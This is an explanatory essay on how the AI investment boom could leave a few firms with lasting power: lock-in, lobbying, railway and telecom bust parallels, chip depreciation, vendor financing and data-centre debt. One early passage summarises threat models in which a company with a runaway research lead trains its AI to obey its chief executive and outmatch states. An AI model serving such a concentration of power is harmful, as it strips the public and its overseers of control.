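# How AI could concentrate power without becoming transformative

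## Power, and how AI could concentrate it without becoming transformative

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can make decisions that affect everyone else, who have little means of stopping them. Many researchers and campaigners fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will concentrate power in this way. Most accounts of how this might happen assume *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by replacing most human labour. Anyone who controlled such systems would not need other people's work or, eventually, their consent.

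A few firms and governments could come out of the AI boom lastingly stronger even if AI never transformed the economy or earned back what investors spent on it. Companies and governments are already spending heavily on AI, and this spending is producing data centres, long contracts, surveillance databases, lobbying budgets and friendships between executives and officials. Some of these would outlast the boom. If AI stopped improving next year, a government agency that had moved its records onto one company's system would still have its records there. If the investors lost everything, somebody would still own the data centres.

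### What power is

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They adapted this from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship could carry out his own will despite resistance. Weber had a contest of wills in mind, but the word "including" extends the definition to an actor who gets its way because nobody resists, perhaps because nobody can see an alternative. A company that runs a ministry's computers may be in that position for years.

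In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes authoritative power, in which someone gives commands and others knowingly obey, from diffuse power, which spreads without commands. Markets are his standard example of diffuse power. People feel a market's constraints as impersonal, even natural, and may stop noticing them.

Mann traces power to four sources, which he treats as four ways of organising people:

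- Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Churches have held it, and so have nationalist and socialist movements.
- Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides.
- Military power is organised physical violence, the power of direct coercion.
- Political power belongs to the state, which makes rules and settles disputes within a territory.

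Most theorists treat the military as part of the state. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the American sociologist G. William Domhoff gives Mann's reasons for separating them, the plainest being that generals sometimes overthrow governments. He also stresses that one kind of power can turn into another, as energy changes form. Money can become political influence, and a religion can raise an army. Mann thinks that no single source of power can determine the shape of a whole society, so wealth alone does not make an AI company a ruler. Its power also depends on how much influence its money, or other people's dependence on the company, gives it over the other three sources.

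### The usual argument, and what it needs

Stead and Hobbs use the word "extreme" only for a scenario in which AI lets a single actor or small group gain great power, they use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Arguments that AI leads to this scenario usually rest on at least one of two premises, both of which require very capable AI.

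One premise concerns labour. Rulers have always needed soldiers who will fight, clerks who will process the papers and workers who will produce something to tax. Because all of them can refuse, ordinary people have a say. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about those near the top, noting that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could mount a coup, and company bosses have depended on boards and executives. If loyal machines can do these jobs, refusal no longer matters. But this holds only if the machines do nearly all of the work. If they do nine-tenths of an army's work and the last tenth is indispensable, the soldiers who do it can still refuse.

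The other premise is a runaway lead in AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Could a company overpower nations?*. While people do the research, a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor has only slightly more capable AI. Once AI systems do the research, and each generation speeds up the next, a three-month lead could amount to what used to be years of progress. Cotra sees a good chance that the leader would then quickly build systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company might train it to obey the chief executive, or keep it in-house and use it to design weapons. Cotra states that all this depends on how quickly AI systems speed up AI research.

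Both premises are plausible. AI at the end of 2026 is highly capable and improving quickly. The strongest models write software, help with research and carry out long assignments with little supervision. Cotra pointed out in June that AI could already find so many security holes in important software that developers had to use AI to patch them in time. She also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, so no company had yet gained a runaway lead.

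Ability alone does not give an AI system power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. To have wider influence, it needs a channel, such as a software tool, a set of permissions or an organisation that acts on its output. People create these channels through purchases, contracts and laws, and the channels may remain long after the AI has stopped improving.

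### The claim that it does not matter whether AI works

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) go much further in *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the industry's present course disenfranchises large parts of the public "whether or not the technology even works well, on its own terms". They add that it often does not. That remark is out of date, but their claim does not depend on it, or on their view that talk of artificial general intelligence mainly serves the companies selling it. The claim also differs from the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, since a person could accept it and still expect AI to advance quickly.

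AI that works badly could still make its owners powerful. One reason given is that they already had the resources AI needs. Large technology firms controlled the computing power, data, specialists and routes to customers before the boom began. At the start of 2023, new companies seemed ready to upset the market, but two years later OpenAI had Microsoft behind it, and Anthropic had Amazon and Google. Developers need more computing power to build bigger models, and the AI Now Institute argues that this dependence leaves the firms that own the cloud (computing that customers rent over the internet) best placed to profit. The institute calls public investment in AI infrastructure at best a hedge and at worst a subsidy for these firms' risky bets, and expects it to commit the public to years of costs and prolong the same companies' dominance.

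The report is a call to action against the industry, but it also qualifies its own thesis. The same summary calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the power is secure whatever the technology does, unless the two descriptions fit different parts of it, as they probably do. A share price that rests on hopes of superintelligence is probably less secure than ownership of the building where a ministry keeps its records. To tell which parts would last, we need a mechanism behind AI Now's claim, and economists had described two good candidates before the current boom.

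### Dependence, and money that buys rules

Albert Hirschman explained how dependence becomes power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany in mind. When two countries trade, both gain, but one may have far more to lose if the trade stops. In the 1930s Germany came to dominate the trade of several small countries in south-eastern Europe, while each of them was a minor partner for Germany. Germany's ability to stop trading gave it power over them without its having to do so. Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. Its strength depends on how much the weaker side gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find a substitute, and whether groups inside the weaker country have come to depend on the trade and will argue for keeping it.

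*Leverage*, in this sense, is the power an actor has because others depend on what it supplies, owns or could withdraw. Companies can have it as well as countries. A customer's *switching cost* is the money, time and risk involved in moving to another supplier, and *lock-in* occurs when a customer stays because switching would cost more than staying.

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, explains how a customer can become tied to one supplier without doing anything foolish. The buyer of a custom-made machine can choose among manufacturers until signing a contract. Once work begins, buyer and maker are stuck with each other, because the machine is probably worth more to this buyer than to anyone else and this maker can probably finish it most cheaply. No contract foresees everything, so the two must bargain over whatever it left out, and the result depends on who owns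 the half-built machine and who can more easily wait. A government agency that has spent three years fitting its work around one firm's AI software is in much the same position.

Hirschman's reasoning also narrows AI Now's claim. Threatening to cut off a supply gives no leverage over a customer who gains nothing from it. Leverage over customers therefore requires that AI, or the storage and software that come with it, be useful enough that customers would be worse off without it, but it doesn't require AI to keep improving.

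Zingales is mainly interested in how dominant firms turn to politics. Firms use money to get political power and use that power to make more money, a danger he calls the "Medici vicious circle" after the family that ruled Florence. A firm with market power can influence officials more easily than a small competitor can, and it has more reason to, because a hostile government could take more from it. Favourable rules then keep competitors out, which adds to the firm's market power. Without such protection, dominance can be brief. The video-rental chain Blockbuster had a network of shops that no newcomer could easily match, but it lost that advantage when people began to get films over the internet.

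The East India Company shows how long wealth and political power can reinforce each other. In 1600 it received a fifteen-year trading monopoly. It lobbied and paid bribes for extensions, and lent the British Treasury £3.2 million. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough shares in the competitor to force a merger. The last part of the monopoly, on tea, ended in 1833.

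Much of the modern evidence in Zingales's essay consists of suggestive cases. He cites research by Lambert, who found regulators 44.7 per cent less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobby, but those banks may differ from other banks in other respects too. He also admits he is puzzled by how little companies spend on lobbying. Google spent about $16 million in 2014, a tiny fraction of its revenue. Zingales thinks companies gain influence mainly through less visible means, above all the unspoken prospect of a good job after public office. This is plausible but hard to test, because a small lobbying budget is consistent with both great influence and none.

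If Zingales is right that promises of future jobs give firms influence, that influence depends on how likely the firm is to survive. He notes that at the height of the financial crisis, job offers from Citigroup lost their credibility while those from JP Morgan kept theirs. An AI company that depends on investors' money would likewise lose this kind of influence in a crash. A company with a profitable older business would keep it, and might face fewer competitors for ministers' attention.

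### Two shortfalls and three futures

People who doubt the AI boom often confuse two ways it could disappoint. In a *capability shortfall*, AI systems turn out less able than their promoters said. In a *revenue shortfall*, AI earns too little to repay the money invested in it, however able the systems are. Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable", and when products are that similar, customers can switch sellers to get a lower price, until little profit is left. A very good technology can therefore be a bad investment. Bad software can also make money if its customers can't afford to replace it. Progress in 2026 makes a large capability shortfall look less likely than it did when AI Now published its report, but it does much less to rule out a revenue shortfall, because progress is expensive and does not bring in money by itself.

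AI has three broad possible futures. It may become transformative, in which case the arguments about labour and runaway leads apply fully. It may prove useful and roughly repay its cost. Or it may disappoint investors, and spending may collapse. A collapse would not show that AI was weak, because a revenue shortfall alone could cause it. Models as good as today's, or better, might keep running in data centres that their first owners had to sell.

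Asking whether a particular source of leverage would survive if AI progress stopped tomorrow, and whether it would survive if investors lost their money, helps show how much it depends on which future arrives.

A lead in model quality probably fails the first question, because competitors a few months behind would catch up. A locked-in customer's dependence passes, because moving its records would cost just as much after progress stopped. The question about investors is harder to answer, because someone would buy a bankrupt company's assets, most likely someone with cash to spare, and the leverage may end up in fewer hands than before. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and all three had large businesses before the boom. They also report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market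 by value in the first quarter of 2026, but that share comes from selling new chips, which few people would buy in a collapse.

### What "durable" requires

None of this shows that anyone has lost power permanently, since a competitor, a court or an invention often breaks up a concentrated industry. Sienicki and Sienicki use the phrase "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Dependence alone does not meet that standard. Neither does handing decisions to machines, so long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a ministry locked in to one supplier, in a country with a working parliament, falls far short of permanent disempowerment.

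But power can last a very long time without being permanent. The East India Company's monopoly ended after 233 years. By then the company had ruled Bengal and raised the land tax there a year after the drought of 1769. By Zingales's count, more than ten million people starved. American big business also lost much of its political power. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, made antitrust enforcement easier in 1914 and split commercial from investment banking in 1933. Zingales estimates that restoring the balance took four decades of reform.

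Leverage can be durable without amounting to permanent disempowerment, but it must meet two conditions. First, it must outlast the boom that created it, which the questions about progress and investors are meant to assess. Second, the ordinary remedies, such as changing supplier, going to court, passing a law or voting a government out, must be too hard for the people affected to use, or partly controlled by whoever holds the leverage. Sienicki and Sienicki's three safeguards are a good guide to whether a remedy still works, and one safeguard can be lost while another remains. For example, a ministry that has a legal right to cancel its contract but no other supplier to sign with has kept its decision rights but lost the safeguard of replacement.

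## The data-centre boom compared with the railway boom

More than a hundred American railway companies went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1873, and others failed in the 1890s. By the early 1900s, seven groups of owners controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Writers on AI often compare the data-centre boom to the railway boom, which lost investors a lot of money but still left a few people with lasting power.

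Writers also compare the two booms because of the sums involved. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American data centres and their power supplies will need about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. Railway investment was 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman compares the two figures in *AI's railroad to corruption* and fears that AI will also bring back the bribery and monopolies of that period. The $10.3 trillion is a forecast, and a bust would leave investment below it. That case matters here because the railways show what can happen to the distribution of power after investment collapses.

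### Bankrupt companies, rich owners

Congress wanted a railway to the Pacific to keep California in the Union during the Civil War, so in 1862 and 1864 it granted two companies land and bonds to build one. Richard White, a leading historian of these lines, told Thompson (2025) in an interview for *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* that the government carried the risk while private companies kept the profit. The promoters knew nothing about running railways. Eastern railwaymen calculated that the West had too little traffic for the lines to pay for themselves, and Congress had to double the subsidies to get building started.

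The companies borrowed the rest, much of it in Germany. They issued bonds against their equipment, their track, the land they were supposed to sell to settlers, and eventually their future profits. Investors were so doubtful that a $100 bond might bring in only $75 or $80, so the companies owed more than they had received. The promoters could still get rich because they weren't responsible for the debt. They drew money out of the companies and left the losses to shareholders and bondholders.

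The bank of Jay Cooke, who had helped finance the Union's war, collapsed in 1873. Its failure wiped out more than a hundred railways and set off a five-year depression, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Crashes followed in the early 1880s and the 1890s, and White says most of the period's busts began with the railways.

The railway companies gained political influence before they were profitable. White credits them with creating modern lobbying and says that they by and large bought Congress. They did favours for politicians, bankers and businessmen whom they called "friends", and the friends returned them. The claim about Congress is sweeping, and he made it in conversation, but the timing of the companies' influence matters more than the exact degree of corruption. The companies were in debt and kept failing, but borrowed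 money bought influence as well as profits would have.

Ownership became concentrated after the crashes, largely through the bankruptcies. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, describes how a syndicate under the banker J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway and combined the main lines in the East. Edward Harriman controlled the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific, and James J. Hill dominated the northern routes. A bankrupt line still had its track, and the towns along it still needed trains, so whoever took over the company also gained its hold on those customers.

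### Why farmers gained anyway

Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, focuses more on farmers, who became more productive even though investors lost money and a few groups ended up with the railways. With a line to Chicago, a farmer in Iowa could specialise in one crop and sell to a bigger market, which justified buying machinery. The farmer kept the gain that was left after paying the railway for freight.

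Three limits kept railway owners from taking more. Railways had to act as common carriers, serving all comers and charging by weight and distance instead of taking a share of the crop's value. They could only guess from the volume of freight which farms were most profitable. And farming needed different skills, capital and management from running trains, so railways had trouble entering it, and regulators stopped them when they tried to extend their dominance into other businesses.

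Track also lasted. Lines from the 1880s were still worth running in the 1920s, so the benefits went on for decades whoever owned them.

The limits on pricing came partly from legislation. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but Kshirsagar notes that the limits took effect only about two decades later. For some thirty years after the panic, farmers had little legal protection against a railway with no competitor nearby. White is also less positive about what the new lines did for the West, since parts of Utah, Nevada and the western plains had little to sell, and crops from further east glutted the market. Cheap transport created large gains overall, but the farmers' share depended a good deal on a long political fight.

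Electricity followed a similar course. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion. The industry settled into regional monopolies, but its power stations and transmission lines remained useful for forty to fifty years. Factories replaced a central steam engine and its belts with separate electric motors, which let them rearrange their floors and eventually run assembly lines. Utilities charged regulated rates per kilowatt-hour, so the price did not depend on how well a manufacturer used the power.

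The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s went bust between 2000 and 2003, and a handful of carriers absorbed much of what they had built. Internet businesses grew up on the cheap cable, some of which is still in use. Carriers sold bandwidth by the month or by the gigabyte and could not easily tell which websites were succeeding. The industry consolidated even though Congress had rewritten telecommunications law in 1996 to encourage competition. According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, financial and technological forces favoured large firms that could bundle services and subsidise one with the profits from another.

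### What is different about AI

Kshirsagar doubts that an AI bust would leave behind anything as useful as the railways. AI chips last a few years, whereas railway track lasted decades. The *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing, also face none of the limits placed on railway owners.

AI companies charge business customers per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so a customer's bill grows as its product succeeds. No regulator caps the rate. Providers can also see from usage which products are catching on, and a hyperscaler can build its own versions. Microsoft and Google already sell office software, so they would be entering markets they know. Kshirsagar adds that a company such as Netflix once rented servers and ran its own code on them, whereas an AI product does much of its reasoning inside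 the supplier's model, an arrangement he calls "renting cognition".

The point about prices is the weakest of these. A flat price per token does not give the supplier a share of the customer's profit, any more than a flat price per kilowatt-hour did. Either regulation or competition keeps a supplier from raising it, and AI has several competing suppliers of similar quality. The point about suppliers seeing their customers' business is stronger. A contract could forbid a supplier to exploit what it sees, but the customer would have trouble proving a breach.

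Kshirsagar's argument holds whether or not there is a bust. If hyperscalers can capture most of what their customers gain, they may earn enough to justify the spending, and those gains are then concentrated in the hyperscalers. If they can't, a bust follows, weaker companies fail, and only those rich enough to keep buying new chips survive.

### The "capital subsidy"

In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), Kshirsagar and Chen argue that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because they run hot and almost continuously and because much faster chips soon replace them. Under the accounting rule of *depreciation*, companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, and for AI chips they use periods of up to six years.

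If companies buy $300 billion of chips and spread the cost over six years, they record an expense of $50 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the expense should be $100 billion a year, so reported profits are $50 billion a year too high for the first three years. In years four to six, the companies must still record $50 billion a year for chips they have already had to replace.

Kshirsagar and Chen's own estimate is smaller. They take $300 billion as all AI infrastructure spending in 2025 and count only half of it as short-lived hardware. The difference is then $25 billion a year, or $75 billion over three years. That $75 billion covers one year's purchases. Companies buy chips every year, and the differences overlap, as they would if companies bought $300 billion of chips annually:

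| Year | Expense if chips last six years ($bn) | Expense if chips last three years ($bn) | Extra reported profit ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 5 | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 6 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The extra profit peaks in the third year and is gone by the sixth if spending stays level. While spending grows, the extra profit grows too, which makes it hard to see how much it flatters the results until the growth stops.

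Kshirsagar and Chen call the extra profit a *capital subsidy* and trace its effects on customers. A hyperscaler that reports healthy profits can raise money cheaply, so it can offer low-priced computing to an AI developer it has backed (as Microsoft has backed OpenAI and Amazon has backed Anthropic). The developer can then charge its business customers less, and those customers spend months fitting their systems, security certificates and staff training around its models. By the time the true cost of the chips becomes clear, the customers would find it too hard to switch. They have also started to buy the hyperscaler's storage, databases and security services, so the hyperscaler can profit overall even if the AI itself never covers its costs. Kshirsagar and Chen compare this with Google's search engine, which kept its users for years although a competitor was one click away.

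The first step in the argument is the weakest, because the subsidy gives the companies no cash. They pay for the chips in full on the day they buy them, and the depreciation schedule changes only when the expense appears in the accounts. Rajgopal (2026) writes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a longer assumed life raises profit "though nothing real has changed". For the subsidy to affect prices, investors must take reported profits at face value, or managers must base prices on them. Some investors evidently don't take them at face value, since analysts at Barclays had already cut their forecasts of the companies' earnings by up to 10 per cent.

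But the rest of the sequence can happen without dishonest accounting. A hyperscaler with a very profitable older business can sell AI below cost for years and keep honest books. Investors who hope for huge returns can also fund below-cost sales. Lasting power depends on somebody funding low prices while customers are choosing a supplier, and on those customers finding it costly to switch later.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

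The boom also runs partly on *vendor financing*, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Telecommunications equipment makers did this heavily in the late 1990s. Lucent committed $8.1 billion (about 24 per cent of its annual revenue), Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. The sales raised the makers' revenue and share prices. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of the new local telephone companies went bankrupt, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion of loans to customers.

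Kshirsagar and Chen describe a similar loop around the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia owned about 7 per cent of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing for AI. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips, for about $7.5 billion, and had signed contracts worth $22.4 billion to supply OpenAI. Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI, and in September 2025 it announced it would invest up to $100 billion more. They put Nvidia's investments and commitments at about $110 billion, or 67 per cent of a year's revenue.

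Nearly all of that figure comes from one announcement about future investment that Nvidia could have cancelled, so it is less alarming than it looks beside Lucent's 24 per cent. Kshirsagar and Chen also point out that nobody has alleged fraud, which was part of several of the telecoms failures. Vendor financing does make true demand harder to measure, because the same dollar can be counted as an investment, a contract and a sale. It also speeds up construction and, with it, the signing of customers.

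The bigger contrast they draw with telecoms is in what a bust leaves behind. After 2001, new companies bought fibre and switching equipment at fire-sale prices and used it to compete with the old ones, so the bust was wasteful but good for competition. They argue that a newcomer couldn't compete using three-year-old chips.

### Three scenarios, and the one that was missing

How long the advantage lasts depends, for Kshirsagar and Chen, on technology and on how hard it is to switch. They describe three possibilities:

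- Models keep improving as developers spend more on training. Customers pay for the best model, and the companies that built the largest training centres first stay ahead.
- Models level off and customers are stuck. Many models are good enough, but the cost of switching keeps customers with their first supplier even when a newcomer is better and cheaper.
- Models level off and customers can move easily. Much of the early spending turns out to be waste, and newcomers with newer equipment compete on price.

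In October 2025 Kshirsagar and Chen thought continued improvement in AI was "increasingly implausible" and that AI would most likely level off with its customers locked in. They were wrong about improvement, because AI advanced rapidly through 2026.

The year didn't match Kshirsagar and Chen's first possibility either. They assumed that if models kept improving, quality would set the suppliers apart, but the leading companies improved together and stayed within months of one another. They have no scenario for fast progress with several near-equal suppliers, which is roughly what happened.

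Fast progress can encourage customers to switch suppliers or make it easier for them to stay. Rapid improvement gives customers a reason to pay for a move that they would lack if every model were merely good enough. But a customer whose present supplier releases a new model every few months gets most of the improvement without moving. If suppliers stay nearly level, the second effect is probably stronger, and lock-in survives even while models keep improving. If one supplier falls a year behind, its customers will probably pay to switch. Lock-in of this kind protects a company that keeps up, so being able to keep paying for new chips matters more than it would appear from Kshirsagar and Chen's favourite scenario.

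### How long the chips last

The claim that chips wear out in one to three years rested mainly on an anonymous Google engineer's estimate that a heavily used graphics processing unit, or GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI), would survive one to two years and three at most. The operators' records reviewed in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) count strongly against it. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. One academic cluster ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s for 146 days, and replaced six chips in all, which is less than 1 per cent a year for either type.

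Zeoli also explains a figure that people often quote on the other side, an annual chip failure rate of about 9 per cent. Faulty chips and memory interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days, and the figure treats each interruption as a failed chip. But a restart fixes most memory errors, so the figure overstates how many chips failed permanently.

A chip that still works may not be worth running. Kshirsagar and Chen calculate that an H100 costs about five times as much per token as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came two years later. On that basis Kshirsagar expected a data centre full of H100s to be almost worthless in a bust in 2027. But for most of 2026 older chips stayed valuable. In August CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that the company had signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, a 2020 design, and that prices for older chips were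 "at or above where it was years ago", according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave rents out old chips, so Intrator had an interest in saying this, but prices on the open market also rose. In early September renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, on the Korean site iNews24.

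In the same report, the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. If a Blackwell chip does four or five times the work, hardly anyone who could get one at that price would choose an H100. Customers were renting old chips because they could not get enough new ones. High rents for old chips during a shortage are weak evidence of what those chips would rent for in a glut.

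The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to figures relayed in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社). The agency attributed this to new American export controls, which had temporarily stranded chips in the domestic market, more expensive borrowing, and delays in building data centres, which had reduced demand for chips. SpaceX cut its hourly price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

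Some AI start-ups also seem to have rented more servers than they needed. Brokers told reporters that several were quietly trying to rent out the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

The fall in chip rents bears on the claim that a bust would leave nothing of use to newcomers, because the chips that became cheaper were new. Eugene Cheah, who runs a small company called Featherless AI, signed three- to five-year contracts for Blackwell chips at 20 per cent below October's average rent, the kind of bargain that new telephone companies got after 2001. But a few weeks of falling prices are not a bust, and export controls have nothing to do with whether AI is profitable.

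Kshirsagar and Chen assume that the chips on sale in a crash will be two or three generations old. But when spending is rising fast, most of the stock is new. Capital spending by the five largest American builders of data centres will roughly double between 2025 and 2026, so about two-thirds of what they buy in those two years will date from 2026. If a crash came in 2027, much of the hardware on sale would be about a year old. Newcomers could still get a bargain, though it would not last as long as cheap fibre did, because they would need to find the money for the next generation of chips.

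### What the accounts show

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His critics agree that the accounts need scrutiny but mostly think he has identified the wrong problem. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the current estimates of equipment life reasonable, even though companies have extended them several times. He objects that when a company revises an estimate, the new one applies only to the future.

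Rajgopal illustrates this with a $40,000 chip that is expected to last four years. The expense is $10,000 a year, so $20,000 remains after two years. If the company then decides the chip will last six years in all, it spreads the $20,000 over the remaining four years, and the annual expense drops to $5,000. Profit rises immediately, and the earlier years are not corrected. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported that Microsoft lengthened the assumed lives of its data-centre assets in July 2026 to moderate the effect of its spending.

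Zeoli makes a different criticism, which is probably the best version of the capital-subsidy argument. A chip earns most of its money in its first years, when it is among the fastest available, but companies spread its cost evenly over its useful life. Early profits therefore look too high even if six years is the right estimate of that life. Most chips now in service are young, so this currently inflates profits across the whole industry.

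Kshirsagar and Chen also raised the consultancy Bain's estimate of the shortfall in AI revenue by 2030, from about $800 billion a year to more than $1.5 trillion, to allow for shorter chip lives. This step is shaky. They divide up to $350 billion of annual spending by a 15 per cent return on capital to get about $2.3 trillion of required revenue, but the divisor should be the share of revenue that a company can afford to spend on equipment, not a rate of return. Their starting figure is also out of date. They put the industry's capital spending in 2030 at $250 billion to $300 billion, and companies passed that level in 2025.

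Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. That would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses bring in, so their combined *free cash flow*, the cash that remains after capital spending, would be negative. As recently as November 2025, Thompson wrote that the big technology companies had paid for most data centres out of their own cash, but that borrowing had jumped that autumn.

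Revenue is growing too. After October's results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) called AI demand "hot" and the spending "monstrous". CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $2.58 billion in the second quarter. Strong demand makes a collapse less likely, but it doesn't show that the investment will be profitable, because the cost the companies have to recover is also doubling. Rajgopal says of old chips that whether they work is a separate question from whether they earn a good return.

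### Who holds the debt

Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the companies are raising money now that they don't have enough cash of their own. An outside developer or investment fund owns the data centre, banks and private lenders finance it, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease. The lenders are willing to finance it because a rich company has promised to pay rent. AI developers get their computing the same way, in effect relying on the hyperscaler's credit. Much of the debt stays off the hyperscalers' books, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the arrangement makes the risks more closely linked and harder to see.

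In a bust, if tenants stopped paying for AI data centres, lenders and investment funds could take possession of them. Something similar happened with the railways, when the banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate gained its lines by reorganising companies that could not pay their debts. The lenders and funds would have little interest in running an AI business and would look for a tenant or a buyer.

The buildings and power supplies of AI data centres would outlast the computing equipment and could be sold to new owners. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on power infrastructure. Kshirsagar's contrast with railway track, which lasted for decades, is fair for the equipment but leaves out the other third of the cost. A third of the whole $10.3 trillion would be more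 than $3 trillion of buildings and power supplies. Developers now find a site with a reliable grid connection as hard to secure as chips, and a new owner can fill an old building with new machines. The sites are this boom's closest equivalent to railway track, and they may be harder to duplicate.

### Open models and falling prices

Kshirsagar's main hope is *open-weight* models, AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. A customer who can run a comparable model elsewhere does not have to accept a high price. He suggests that these models might be the useful thing a bust leaves behind. Unlike railway track, a published file does not wear out, and no one can buy it up.

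The prices support him. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven open-weight and eight closed models. The cheapest open model of similar ability did a task for about a fifth of what a closed model cost. Customers who rented chips and ran a model themselves could cut the cost to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens. Ornn runs a market in computing and has an interest in showing that old chips are useful. The lowest costs also assume that the rented machines are always busy, which few customers could manage. Even if the true saving were half as large, it would limit what closed suppliers could charge for routine work.

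Open models do less to limit the other sources of power. Most customers will still run them on a hyperscaler's computers, so if AI developers lose control over prices, the companies that own data centres may gain. Companies also choose whether to publish their models, and they do so for their own reasons. Meta, for example, released its models to shape the market while making its money from advertising. After a bust, the models already published would still be available, but there might not be enough money to train their successors.

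*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, takes a more optimistic view of concentration. It argues that the AI industry is very innovative despite having few companies. Profits from market power can pay for innovation, so breaking up that power might raise prices and lower quality in the long run. Progress in 2026 fits this account well. But the account covers only prices and quality, and the railways' customers complained about more than those. A company can offer an excellent, cheap product and still have more influence over a government than that government's voters do.

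### After a bust

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) fears that an AI bust like those of the railways would let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, and the telecoms industry he oversaw had already been through a similar bust and consolidation. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and Verizon eventually acquired what was left of it. Level 3 Communications bought the assets of several failed competitors.

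Whether the same would happen in AI depends on who had cash. Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as the likely survivors because of their continuous free cash flow. In 2026 they and Oracle are together spending more than they earn, so his reason is weaker now. But they could restore their cash flow quickly, because most of the spending is on things they have not yet bought. A company that stopped ordering chips would soon have hundreds of billions of dollars a year from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. An independent AI developer that stopped would still owe rent on its servers and would have no older business to cover it.

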